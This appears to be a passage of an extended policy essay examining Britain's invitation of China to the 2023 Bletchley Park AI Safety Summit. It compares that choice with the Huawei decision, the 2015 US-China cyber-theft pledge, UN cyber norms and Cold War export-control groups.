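Truss also argued that Beijing's attitude to AI was "fundamentally different" from the West's, because the Chinese government valued the technology for state control and national security. Sunak had already called China increasingly authoritarian in his July statement, so he could hardly dispute her point about state control. Sihao Huang, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China was doing leading research on computer vision and using it for surveillance at home, somewhat against the values it endorsed in international agreements.

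Western governments also treat AI as a tool for national security. In June, when Ellwood and Kearns were asking for China to be invited, Lord Sedwill, a former British national security adviser, called AI "the future of defence capability". The model testing that Britain negotiated at the summit was also meant to protect national security.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, gave the most direct reply. He told City A.M. in *UK minister* that the summit would discuss safety, not how to advance the technology, which Britain "would not want to share with anybody but our allies". On this view, it does not matter why a government wants powerful AI as long as it also wants to avoid disasters. For example, a regime that watches its citizens through cameras still has reason to fear a terrorist with an engineered virus.

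Clifford also told the committee that Chinese rules on AI were already much stricter than anything in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict its models more tightly. In his account, the control that Truss complained about was a reason to think that Beijing could restrain its companies. This argument is only half convincing, because a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square may still help someone plan a cyberattack, and Clifford did not claim to know how Chinese officials tested for that. A paper released in the week of Truss's letter was better evidence of a shared concern. It called for tighter regulation of advanced AI, and its co-authors included Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, and other Chinese academics.

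Truss's point therefore matters more for some parts of the declaration than for others. According to Donelan, the signatories had agreed on protecting human rights, privacy and fairness as well as on catastrophic risks. The Chinese government's signature had little credibility on human rights, and it allowed Beijing to present itself as a defender of principles that British ministers accused it of violating. The different attitude to AI that worried Truss was much less relevant to the risks of biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

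### The Huawei precedent

Truss wrote that concerns about China's attitude to AI had been "a significant factor" when Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, decided in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023) quotes the passage in full. Truss said the decision was right and should have guided the choice of guests for Bletchley Park.

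In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of a network, but nothing in the core that routes calls and data. In March Duncan Smith led a rebellion of Conservative MPs who wanted Huawei out altogether, and the government narrowly won the vote. Then in May the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment that would have to use substitute chips, and in July Dowden announced the removal of Huawei's equipment. Distrust of the Chinese state explains the January limits and the rebellion, but the official reason for the July decision was the US sanction and its effect on British engineers' ability to check the equipment.

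The Huawei case had little to do with Chinese attitudes to AI, but it can still be compared with the summit invitation on other grounds. A phone network depends on its supplier for years of updates, and a hidden flaw could let a foreign intelligence service listen in or switch masts off during a crisis. A conference host does not depend on a visiting delegation in this way after the delegation goes home. The lesson of the Huawei case is that a government should avoid depending on a supplier it distrusts when it cannot check the supplier's work.

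Under that rule, Britain could not rely on Chinese tests of Chinese models or let Chinese officials examine the systems of British and American companies. Ministers observed it by keeping China out of the summit session on security testing. The same reasoning had led the government to block a Chinese-owned company's purchase of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory, as UKTN noted. The precedent does not settle who may sign a statement of principles. Dowden himself evidently saw no conflict between the rule and the invitation, since as deputy prime minister in October 2023 he confirmed that China had accepted.

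### Weakness and appeasement

Duncan Smith objected mainly to engaging with China at all, whatever the summit agreed. In September he said that China was a threat and not part of the "free world", and that until Britain woke up to this, "engaging with them only makes us look weak". In October he called the invitation "astonishing" and said that the government's position "smells of appeasement". He had been drawing this comparison with the 1930s for some time. In Duncan Smith (2023), *I was sanctioned by China*, he called the Intelligence and Security Committee's report a warning against repeating that decade's mistakes.

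Sunak's invitation to a two-day meeting gave China less than appeasement gave Hitler in the 1930s, when he was granted what he demanded, including part of Czechoslovakia, in the hope that he would ask for no more. Sunak could still be accused of conceding status, because a government that wants recognition as a leading power would see some value in a place among the founding countries of AI diplomacy. If a declaration contains no duties, prestige may be the main thing a host has to offer. The objection about status therefore applied to Bletchley Park more directly than the forecast that China would break its promises.

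The timing also helped Duncan Smith's case. Cleverly confirmed China's invitation nine days after news of the arrest broke, so a suspicious observer could conclude that the only consequence for Beijing of an alleged spy in Parliament was a stern conversation in Delhi. Then, in the week before the summit, ministers were still publicly waiting for Beijing to decide whether to attend. Sunak said he could not be certain that Chinese officials would come, and Dowden said on the radio that the government would have to "wait and see who actually turns up", according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

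Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that several leaders of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, seemed likely to miss the summit, and that Chinese attendance would help Britain claim a leading role. Because Britain needed China to attend for this reason, it had less power to set terms.

Duncan Smith offered no evidence about whether Chinese officials saw the invitation as a sign of British weakness. A confident government and a timid one might both have sent it, so the officials could have learned little from it about British resolve. They would have learned more if Sunak had withdrawn it after the arrest, since that would have meant accepting a smaller summit. Sunak argued that including China was perhaps the harder choice but "the right thing to do".

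### What visitors might learn

The arrest also raised fears of espionage. Heren reported that Duncan Smith and other Conservative MPs had warned of a possible Chinese "espionage cell" in Westminster. On the day that Cleverly confirmed the invitation, the technology department was asked in a written parliamentary question what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. Paul Scully, a junior minister, replied four weeks later in a written answer titled *China* (Scully, 2023). He repeated Cleverly's sentence about keeping the public safe and said that the government had judged the invitation to be in the national interest, but he did not describe an assessment.

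On 23 October, Scully also answered a question about whether BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, or businesses linked to it would be at Bletchley Park. He replied that the event would have only about 100 participants, including world leaders and companies at the frontier of AI (Scully, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Camrose's promise not to discuss innovations addresses most of this worry. Officials are also unlikely to steal secrets at an event full of journalists and security staff. But discussing safety can reveal capabilities, since showing how a model might help a hacker also shows what the model can do. Emran Mian, the civil servant responsible for digital technologies, told MPs that each roundtable had drawn on early work by the government's AI taskforce, much of which had not been peer reviewed. Clifford said China had been "fully included" in the first day, so its delegates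 may have seen some of this work.

Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked whether her colleagues could see the presentations too, in private if necessary. Mian said he would have to come back to her. Nothing suggests that the slides contained anything sensitive, and officials who had spent months planning for Chinese guests presumably chose the material carefully. Still, the weakness of the declaration does not rebut the claim about espionage, because a visitor can learn something at a meeting even if it produces no agreement.

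Kearns had wanted China at the summit partly because Britain knew too little about China's AI capabilities and approach. Wu's speech gave at least a hint of what Beijing wanted. He defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, took the remark about rights as a reference to US controls on chip exports.

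### How good was the government's own case?

Ministers' main argument was that China was the second most advanced country in AI, so Britain could not protect its people without involving it. The claim about China's ranking was fair. If a Chinese model could help someone build a biological weapon, people in Britain would be at risk whatever rules Parliament passed. That risk gave Britain a reason to want Chinese companies to behave differently, but it did not show that a two-day summit at Bletchley Park would change their behaviour.

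Before the summit, Camrose said the world could not possibly have a Chinese method of ensuring safety and another method for everyone else, because "that would not be safe". A week after the summit, Clifford predicted much the same split. He told MPs that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as Western countries, although the standards might grow closer over time.

Clifford's practical reason for the separation was that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two groups lived "in two separate universes". Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee who thought it "sensible to invite China", observed that this could change. It did in January 2025, when a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek topped the download charts in Britain and the United States. Safety decisions made in China now affected British users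 directly, which gave ministers a better argument for talking to Beijing than they had in 2023.

Drexel was sceptical about what the talks had achieved. He told Henshall that Chinese leaders might be worried about advanced AI, or might be joining the discussion to gain time for their own development. He thought cooperation unlikely when the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China's AI industry. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replied that Washington and Moscow had agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 without having good relations. The nuclear comparison is of limited use to ministers because the Bletchley Declaration has no equivalent to the inspections of civilian nuclear material that came with the 1968 treaty.

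### China signs and the Commons moves on

China sent Wu, signed the declaration and agreed to take part in an international scientific report on AI risks. When Donelan reported to the Commons on 9 November, she defended the invitation unprompted. None of the twelve MPs who then questioned her objected to China's presence, and only Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, mentioned the country. He congratulated ministers on getting the United States, the EU and China to agree a text.

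The complaints that afternoon were about who had been left out. Two Scottish National Party MPs protested that the government had excluded the devolved administrations, and Labour's Kevin Brennan asked why the creative industries had not been included. Stephen Doughty, also Labour, wanted an urgent assessment of how hostile states were turning AI into a weapon, but he did not name any.

The silence is weak evidence of a change of mind, because neither Truss nor Duncan Smith spoke, and opponents of an invitation have little reason to argue about it after the summit. But supporters could now point to a result. Matt Warman, a former Conservative digital minister, said in PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* that it was an achievement just to have Chinese, American and European officials "talking the same language".

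### The spying case and opinion since

Christopher Cash, the researcher whose arrest had set off the row, had worked with Kearns and other Conservative critics of Beijing. In April 2024 prosecutors charged him and Christopher Berry, who had taught in China, under the Official Secrets Act 1911. Both denied passing secrets to Beijing. Prosecutors dropped the charges in September 2025, a few weeks before the trial, and both men are legally innocent.

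The case failed over the word "threat", which Conservatives had been fighting about in 2023. Under the 1911 Act, it was a crime to pass on information useful to an "enemy". In 2024 a court ruled, in a case about spying for Russia, that an enemy could be any state that threatened national security at the time of the offence. Prosecutors therefore wanted a government witness to say that China had been such a threat between 2021 and 2023. The director of public prosecutions, Stephen Parkinson, said that months of requests had not produced the statement he needed. Keir Starmer, by then the Labour prime minister, answered that officials could only describe the policy of the Conservative government in power at the time.

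That government had avoided the label. Truss was preparing to call China a threat when she lost office, and Sunak preferred "epoch-defining challenge", as Forrest and Devlin noted. His phrase left room for diplomacy, including an invitation to Bletchley Park, and nobody in the 2023 argument seems to have foreseen that the wording might matter in a criminal court. Parliament had by then passed the National Security Act 2023, under which prosecutors do not have to prove that a foreign state is an enemy, but the Act did not apply to earlier conduct. A joint committee of MPs and peers reported in December 2025 that it had found no coordinated attempt to stop the prosecution, but a good deal of confusion between prosecutors and officials.

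Because the case collapsed, the arrest is no longer evidence for excluding China from the summit. The collapse does not refute the wider concern about espionage, which also rested on the work of the intelligence agencies. In November 2025, MI5 warned MPs and peers that Chinese agents were approaching people in Parliament through LinkedIn.

British parliamentarians' current views on China's place in AI talks are harder to establish, as many of those who argued about it in 2023 have left the Commons. Truss, Donelan, Ellwood, Seely and Warman lost their seats at the July 2024 election, and Bell and Clark did not stand. Duncan Smith and Kearns kept their seats, and Jones, who had wanted China in his club of AI nations, became a senior minister. The loudest arguments about China in late 2025 concerned the failed prosecution, and a politician's view of that is a poor guide to her view of a safety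 summit and perhaps even to her view of China. Kemi Badenoch, as business secretary in September 2023, had warned against breaking ties with Beijing. Two years later, as leader of the opposition, she accused Labour of letting the trial collapse to please Beijing.

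## Whether agreements without inspection are kept: the record on cyber operations

Nobody could test Truss's prediction that China would break its word on the Bletchley Declaration, because the declaration required almost nothing that outsiders could check. The promise Obama and Xi made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking is a better test. It was specific, it banned something US officials believed China was doing on a huge scale, and it provided for no inspections. People who cite it usually ask only whether China complied, without separately asking whether Chinese hacking changed, whether the agreement caused the change, and whether anyone outside China could tell.

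### The terms of September 2015

The central promise, set out in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), was that neither the United States nor China would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving its companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help against malicious cyber activity, and to cooperate in investigating cybercrime that came from their own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, and there would be a hotline for requests that ran into trouble. No body had the power to investigate or rule on an alleged theft.

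The agreement did not cover most espionage. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom its officials linked to China, had copied the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A similar theft would not have broken the agreement, because such records help an intelligence service rather than a company. The word "knowingly" also protected a government that could plausibly say it did not know what a hacker was doing. To prove a breach, an accuser would need to know what the thieves meant to do with the files.

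By their own accounts, neither government was giving anything up. US officials said that American agencies spied for national security and did not pass secrets to companies. China denied stealing trade secrets. In 2013, after the security company Mandiant had traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "both irresponsible and unprofessional". The quotation appears in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of Chinese hacking by FireEye, an American company that had since bought Mandiant.

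Obama backed the agreement with legal pressure and the threat of sanctions. In May 2014 US prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers, the first time Washington had charged a foreign state's personnel with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers, and in the weeks before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Beside Xi on the day of the agreement, he asked, "Are words followed by action?" and renewed the threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015). The case is therefore evidence about a promise backed by a threat, and a promise without one might have fared worse.

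### What FireEye counted

FireEye's analysts reviewed 72 groups they suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 they found 262 compromises, which they defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 in other countries, most often Britain. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

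The analysts never had conclusive proof of who was behind an intrusion. They inferred this from clues such as the malware's language settings, the hours the hackers worked, the tools they reused and the kinds of victims they chose. A careful hacker can fake some of these clues, but FireEye argued that human error usually exposes the fakes.

The count covered only intrusions FireEye could see, mainly on the networks of its customers and of victims who had called in its investigators. The monthly chart showed active compromises, so an intrusion that lasted a year was presumably counted in twelve monthly totals. The latest months were probably incomplete, because victims often took months to notice a break-in. These flaws may exaggerate the decline, but they can hardly explain all of it, since it had lasted nearly two years.

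Counting break-ins is also a poor way to measure theft. FireEye listed ten examples of activity against companies from late 2015 to mid-2016, and did not report seeing business files leave the victim's network in any of them. One group had packed up data about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently ready to send. Others broke into four companies in the semiconductor business, where FireEye saw no theft. Navigation software has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye conceded that it could not classify such cases without knowing how the data was used. The fall in break-ins is good evidence that Chinese hackers changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government kept its promise, because the promise concerned the purpose of the hacking.

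### What might have caused the fall

The agreement cannot have caused the first part of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached it. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave more weight to American pressure, public exposure and Xi's reforms of the Chinese military.

The timing fits well with the explanation that American pressure caused the decline. The United States charged the five officers just before the decline began, and intrusions dropped again before Xi's visit, when sanctions looked likely. FireEye thought Chinese officials might have arranged the second drop to avoid embarrassment during the visit.

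Xi's reforms could have reduced hacking even if Washington had done nothing. Since 2012 he had been cracking down on officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends, possibly including hackers who stole for a friendly company in their spare time. At the end of 2015 he put the army's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force, and a more centralised service would probably carry out fewer and better-chosen operations.

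Some of the apparent fall in hacking could be due to the remaining hackers hiding better, since published reports about them may have made them harder to detect. After one such report described a group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group replaced much of its equipment. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, told FCW that the company was not saying China was "packing up and going home", only that China was recalculating how to use cyber espionage.

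FireEye saw no coordinated shift among the groups in the autumn of 2015, though many should have changed course together if Beijing had ordered a halt because of the agreement. One group used the same tools to break into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. The lack of a coordinated shift is evidence against the agreement as the main cause, but it is not decisive, because some of the 72 groups may have been contractors or criminals whom Beijing did not direct.

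The agreement may have kept intrusions low when they might otherwise have risen again. Nobody can rule this out, since we can't observe what China would have done without the agreement. The threat of sanctions and the agreement may also have worked together. Xi could hardly give in publicly to a threat over thefts that his government denied, but he could sign a mutual promise not to commit such thefts.

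### Accusations and denials after 2016

For a time both governments behaved as if the agreement was working, and they recommitted to it at their third ministerial dialogue in December 2016 (China Daily, 2016). Two years later Washington accused China of breaking it. On 20 December 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with taking part in hacking campaigns from about 2006 to 2018. Prosecutors said the men belonged to a group known as APT10 and worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

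APT10 had broken into managed service providers, companies that run other firms' computer systems, and used them to reach clients in at least 12 countries. In *Joint Statement*, the US secretaries of state and homeland security, Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), said they were concerned that this violated Xi's commitments. A US government report on Chinese trade practices that year also found that Beijing was still supporting hacking to steal American intellectual property. China "largely denied" that its policies on technology transfer and intellectual property were a problem, according to Tax Notes' *China's Unfair Trade Practices Continue, U.S. Finds*.

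The charges cover a continuous period that began before the agreement and extended beyond it, although American officials often described the theft as having resumed. If prosecutors were right, part of the Chinese state was breaking the promise while Chinese ministers were renewing it. That gives some support to Truss's premise, although the two men were not in American custody and no court weighed the evidence. The trade war between the two countries began only in 2018, so it cannot explain intrusions that started years earlier.

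The APT10 case also suggests that Chinese access to trade secrets may have fallen much less than FireEye's count of break-ins, because one entry into a service provider could open the networks of many clients. The agency behind the hacking may have changed as well. Mandiant's 2013 accusation and the 2014 charges concerned the army, while the 2018 charges concerned the Ministry of State Security. That would fit a transfer of hacking from the army to the ministry during Xi's military reforms, which could also explain why there were fewer intrusions and why they were more careful.

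China's foreign ministry replied in December 2018 that Washington was inventing facts, and that the Chinese government had never taken part in stealing trade secrets or supported anyone who did. Beijing later made detailed accusations of its own. In 2022 it said the US National Security Agency had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, and in 2025 that the agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. Even if both accusations are true, neither act would break the 2015 agreement, because neither was theft for the benefit of a company.

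A Chinese accusation from December 2024 comes closer to describing a breach. China's cyber emergency centre said that a suspected US intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from a large Chinese technology company and from an institute that designs advanced materials. This would be a breach only if the aim was to help American companies, which Beijing would find as hard to prove as Washington did.

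### Who could tell

Even without inspectors, each government could gather information by monitoring its own country's networks. By 2018, US prosecutors could name two suspects, their employer and the intelligence bureau they allegedly served.

However, the checking was slow. Pompeo and Nielsen said the attacks on service providers dated from at least 2014, four years before their accusation. Some of the delay was a choice, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published advice in April 2017 on defending against the campaign, twenty months before ministers blamed Beijing. Such slow checks do little to reduce the need for trust, because a company can turn a stolen design into a product in four years.

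Accepting the public evidence also required trust in the accuser. According to the UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the National Cyber Security Centre judged that APT10 was "almost certainly" responsible and that its link to China's Ministry of State Security was "highly likely". Ministers then concluded that the ministry was responsible. Governments with their own intelligence on APT10 could check the British judgement against it, but most others had to choose between that judgement, which was based on secret material, and a Chinese denial.

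Monitoring networks can reveal that a government has broken an agreement, but it cannot confirm that the government is complying. In 2016, FireEye could not easily have told whether China had stopped stealing or had learned to hide its thefts. A government that complies therefore gains little trust, which weakens one of its reasons to comply.

### The British and German understandings

Britain obtained its own promise from China four weeks after the United States did. During Xi's state visit in October 2015, the two governments agreed "not to conduct or support" the theft of intellectual property, trade secrets or confidential business information by hacking to gain a competitive advantage. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK-China Joint Statement 2015* (2015) includes this commitment among paragraphs about nuclear power, high-speed rail and a "golden era" in relations. The commitment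 omits the word "knowingly", which makes it slightly stricter on paper than the American version. *UK/China cyber security deal* (2015), published by the technology news site The Register, reports that British officials would not confirm that it was legally binding.

In June 2016 the two governments repeated the promise and agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help, according to a copy of the text held by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In December 2018 Britain said the APT10 campaign showed that elements of the Chinese government were not keeping the promise. Britain had never before publicly blamed any part of the Chinese state for a hacking campaign.

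Britain did not publicly threaten sanctions in 2015. If intrusions had fallen in the United States but not in Britain, the threat of sanctions would have seemed to matter more than the promise. FireEye did not publish a separate trend for Britain, so its figures don't allow this comparison.

Germany's talks went more slowly. The South China Morning Post's *Handshake to end the hacking* (2015) reported that Michael Clauss, the German ambassador in Beijing, said the two countries hoped to sign an agreement against commercial hacking in the first half of 2016. Regular consultations on cyber security had been due to begin in early 2015. In March 2016 Clauss said that China had still not named anyone to hold them with, according to a student who raised the matter with Chancellor Angela Merkel in the German government's *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #20/2016* (2016).

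German and Chinese officials held consultations in May 2018. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint declaration from the fifth German-Chinese intergovernmental consultations* (2018) made these consultations the main forum for cyber security, including violations of trade secrets, and left individual cases to the responsible authorities. Its cyber security paragraph did not repeat the promise to refrain from theft in the American and British agreements. Germany could therefore raise complaints in the consultations, but the declaration gave it no clear commitment to cite.

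### Agreed rules at the United Nations

As these accusations mounted, the same governments kept agreeing on rules for state hacking at the United Nations, where small groups of government experts had discussed the subject since 2004. In 2013 experts from 15 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 countries went further and adopted eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power or water supply, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. None of the norms covered commercial theft, but Obama and Xi welcomed the 2015 report in the same text as their own agreement.

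The next group, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in 2017. Its members disagreed about whether to say explicitly that the laws of war apply and that a victim of hacking has a right of self-defence and may take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the attacker stop). Cuba objected openly that such language would turn cyberspace into a battlefield, and Chinese and Russian experts reportedly shared the concern. The American expert complained that some governments wanted to be free to act online without limits.

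In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies: a working group open to every state, which Russia had proposed, and another small expert group, which the United States wanted. Both reached consensus in 2021, mostly by restating and explaining the norms of 2015. This time the experts mentioned the laws of war, but added that doing so neither legitimised nor encouraged conflict. They referred to a state's right to take measures recognised in the UN Charter and avoided the term "self-defence".

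A second open working group agreed in July 2025 to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. At its first meeting, in March 2026, the members could not adopt an agenda. That July they adopted one for 2026 and 2027, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Every decision needs consensus, so a single state can block it.

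Governments in the new UN Global Mechanism still disagree about whether agreements on cyber operations should be legally binding. At the July session, Russia called for binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while other governments consider the existing norms sufficient and want states to carry them out. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) concludes that the members moved this dispute into a permanent venue without resolving it.

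Governments have also kept many outside experts away from the main sessions. Of the 92 organisations that applied to attend, 50 were turned down after objections from eight states, which did not change their minds in talks with the chair. One state's objection was enough to exclude an organisation, and the state did not have to give a reason. This limits what the body can learn about compliance, because companies and researchers hold much of the evidence about who hacked whom. Two smaller groups, where experts may have more of a say, are due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026.

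### Why the wording survived

A government accused of hacking can deny the act without disputing the rule. China has never claimed a right to steal trade secrets, so it can endorse a ban on theft and reject every accusation without contradicting itself. This is easy under the UN texts because they do not name offenders and no UN body decides whether a state has broken a norm. The 2017 talks failed because states disagreed about how a victim may respond, which was the only part of the text that could have had consequences for an offender.

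Vague wording also makes it easier for a government to deny that it has broken a norm. In February 2024 the United States and several allies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had hidden in American power, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a war. A Chinese government computer-virus centre replied that US agencies had made the story up. Even if the accusation is true, Chinese diplomats could argue that the hidden access did not break the norm, because the norm forbids damage to infrastructure and the access had not damaged anything.

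Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, is more hopeful. She told the July session that states had regularly reached consensus on cyber security when relations were otherwise poor, and that the open working group had built confidence between them. She may be right about the group's practical results, such as a directory of officials whom governments can contact after an attack. The agreed norms are weaker evidence of confidence, because states gave up nothing by accepting them.

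Agreed wording is still useful to accusers. When Britain blamed China for the APT10 campaign, it cited both the 2015 promise and the G20's version. Australia, which had reaffirmed the rule with China in 2017, made the same complaint in its Foreign Minister's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft*. Because Beijing had already agreed that commercial theft was wrong, the two governments had to show only that it had happened, which Beijing denied.

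## Who takes part: restricted groups, open forums and the AI summits

The UN's cyber talks admit every state and let any of them block a decision, so the agreed texts are undemanding. Governments that want to share something valuable, such as access to an unreleased AI model, usually form a smaller group. But they may have the least trust in the government whose cooperation matters most.

Larger groups are less likely to keep a secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing a secret to an outsider. The chance of keeping it is then 82 per cent with ten members, 57 per cent with 28 and 18 per cent with 86. Who joins can matter more than how many join. If the group of ten admits one rival with a 50 per cent chance of passing the secret on, the chance of keeping it falls to 41 per cent, which is lower than if the group had admitted 18 more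 trusted members.

A wide forum can cover more developers. This matters because rules for testing AI models protect people much less if a developer outside the group can release an equally dangerous model. A forum that shares no secrets can also admit a rival safely, but its members then have to agree on wording.

### Export control with and without the rival

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work in Paris in January 1950 without a treaty, and eventually had 17 members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. The members kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses. If a Dutch company wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Moscow, the Dutch government had to ask the other members, and any one of them could block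 the sale.

Governments rarely give others a veto over their companies' exports. CoCom's members did so because they shared an enemy and, in most cases, a military alliance. Some companies still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after misdescribing them to its own government. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. CoCom had no inspectors and relied on each government to police its own exporters.

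CoCom also restricted sales to China, with a strictness that depended on Western politics. In 1952, during the Korean War, the members drew up a longer list of banned goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and other members followed. In the 1980s, when Western governments valued China as a counterweight to Moscow, they let it buy equipment that they still denied to the Soviet Union.

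CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start, and the members gave up their veto over one another's sales. If one member refuses to sell certain dual-use goods, it tells the others, and a member that approves essentially the same sale within three years has to report it. The report comes after the approval, so it may embarrass a government but cannot stop the sale. New members need the consent of every existing member, so any one member could keep China out.

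Because Russia can block additions to Wassenaar's lists, other members have since worked around it, in effect forming a smaller group within the larger one. In 2024 several of them, including Britain, France, Spain and Canada, introduced almost identical national controls on quantum computers. The United States followed in September with its own controls and made trade easier for countries whose rules matched.

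China has taken its complaints about such groups to the UN General Assembly, where it has a vote. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, which objected to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. Most Western governments voted against it.

### Two agendas at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's officials tried to combine a wide forum and a small group in one summit. Matt Clifford, who had prepared it for him, explained the arrangement to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023. All 28 countries took part on the first day, which covered the risks of frontier AI and general ways of reducing them. On the second day the summit divided. Sunak chaired a session on security cooperation for like-minded countries only, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a session for ministers from all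 28, including China's. (Henshall counted 29 signatories to the Bletchley Declaration because the EU signed it too.)

The main result of the ministers' session was an agreement to produce a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI before the next summit. The model was the UN's climate panel, which summarises research so that governments can argue from the same facts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair the work. Governments would nominate the experts, mostly academics, and Clifford thought this important because it let all 28 countries take part on equal terms. The experts would work largely from published research, so a Chinese nominee would pose little risk to anyone's secrets.

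Sunak's session dealt with a much more sensitive subject, the agreement that let the governments of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea test nine developers' models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said that companies could not do this testing alone because they did not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious competitor at the time, and he expected commercial pressure to shorten the next round. The testers would see a company's product before its customers did, and would examine it using intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons. Britain had also obtained "logging-free access", which meant that a company would not use the testers' questions in a later model.

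Agreement was harder to reach in the wide forum, even on general principles. Clifford told MPs that officials had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level", and that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious beforehand. He said openly released models were among the hardest subjects. Supporters saw them as more transparent and as a way to avoid depending on a few American companies, while opponents warned that nobody could recall a dangerous model once it was public.

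The division also confused outsiders. Aaron Bell, a Conservative on the committee, said reports had assumed that Chinese officials were absent on the second day, until China said its minister had been there. Clifford confirmed that the minister had attended but said the delegation had taken no part in that day's public events.

Before the summit, a press report described a plan to let Chinese officials attend only half of it. In September The Independent reported that Sunak's representatives were still discussing with China and other countries "the precise nature of their participation". Clifford insisted to Bell that the plan had not changed and had always included a broad track and a restricted one. But he also said that officials decided early on to make the first day inclusive, and "then realised" that they had enough material for the ministers to continue on the second. The reported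 plan may therefore have been an early version of the agenda, in which China would have left after the first day.

### Separate markets or missing trust?

Bell asked why China had not signed up to model testing. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because British officials had judged early on that they could not have that conversation with China. He called the issue "jurisdictional", because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and the like-minded countries were dealing with the companies on their own territory. As a second reason, he cited these countries' "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation".

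Having citizens who used the models was not enough to get a government into the testing agreement. People in Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria could use ChatGPT in 2023, and their governments had signed the declaration, but none of the four took part. The lack of close security cooperation explains their absence better, and probably China's too.

The markets were also not quite as separate as Clifford suggested. In August 2023 the Chinese company Alibaba had released a version of its Qwen model that anyone could download. A programmer in London could misuse it without being a customer in the usual sense. Clifford's argument has since become much weaker. People downloaded Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's Gemma models across 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries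 to choose* (2026).

The argument about security cooperation is much stronger. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may contain clues to designing one, which is a good reason to keep the tests and the unreleased models within a small group. It is a weaker reason to avoid the subject altogether, because governments could have discussed which dangers they test for, and at what stage, without sharing the test questions.

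Bell also asked what it would mean for the world if China stayed out of the testing, and what Beijing had said about it. Clifford pointed to China's strict domestic regulation, but reported no Chinese position on testing and did not want to speculate about what China would do. British officials had kept testing off the shared agenda, which may have left them little chance to learn China's position.

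### Who came and who signed after Bletchley

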